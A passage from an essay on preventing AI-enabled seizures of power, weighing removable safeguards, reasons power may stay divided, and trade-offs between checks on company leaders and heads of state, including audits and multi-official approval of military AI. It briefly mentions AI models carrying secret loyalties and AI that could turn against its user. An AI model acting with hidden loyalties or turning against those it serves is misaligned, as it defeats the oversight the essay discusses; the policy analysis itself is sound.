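A powerful leader could also remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards would prevent some attempts. That is plausible, but it gives little reason to think the safeguards would stop someone who has already decided to try.

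Power might also stay divided without special measures. 80,000 Hours considers extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems, but gives several reasons it might not happen. AI's feedback on its own development may be too weak to give any company a large lead. People who already have power, including voters and the media, will try hard to keep it. A would-be dictator might distrust AI that could turn against him. Today's leading models are close in capability, which supports the doubt about a large lead and makes a takeover by a company leader less likely. It is much less reassuring about a head of state, who could seize power using AI that everyone else had too.

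Safeguards against one group can strengthen another. Closer government supervision makes it harder for a company leader to seize power, but it may give a president more control over the same AI. The June memo could stop a company from secretly altering military AI, but it could also stop the company from switching the AI off if the government used it illegally. Putting all advanced AI development into one national project might reduce racing and improve security, but no independent company would then have good enough AI to check the project's models for secret loyalties.

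Some measures avoid this trade-off better than others. Audits that report to the legislature as well as the president make abuse by either a company or the government easier to discover. Requiring several officials to approve major uses of military AI would also limit abuse by both, but it would slow the army down in an emergency, which is also when leaders could most easily justify suspending the rule.
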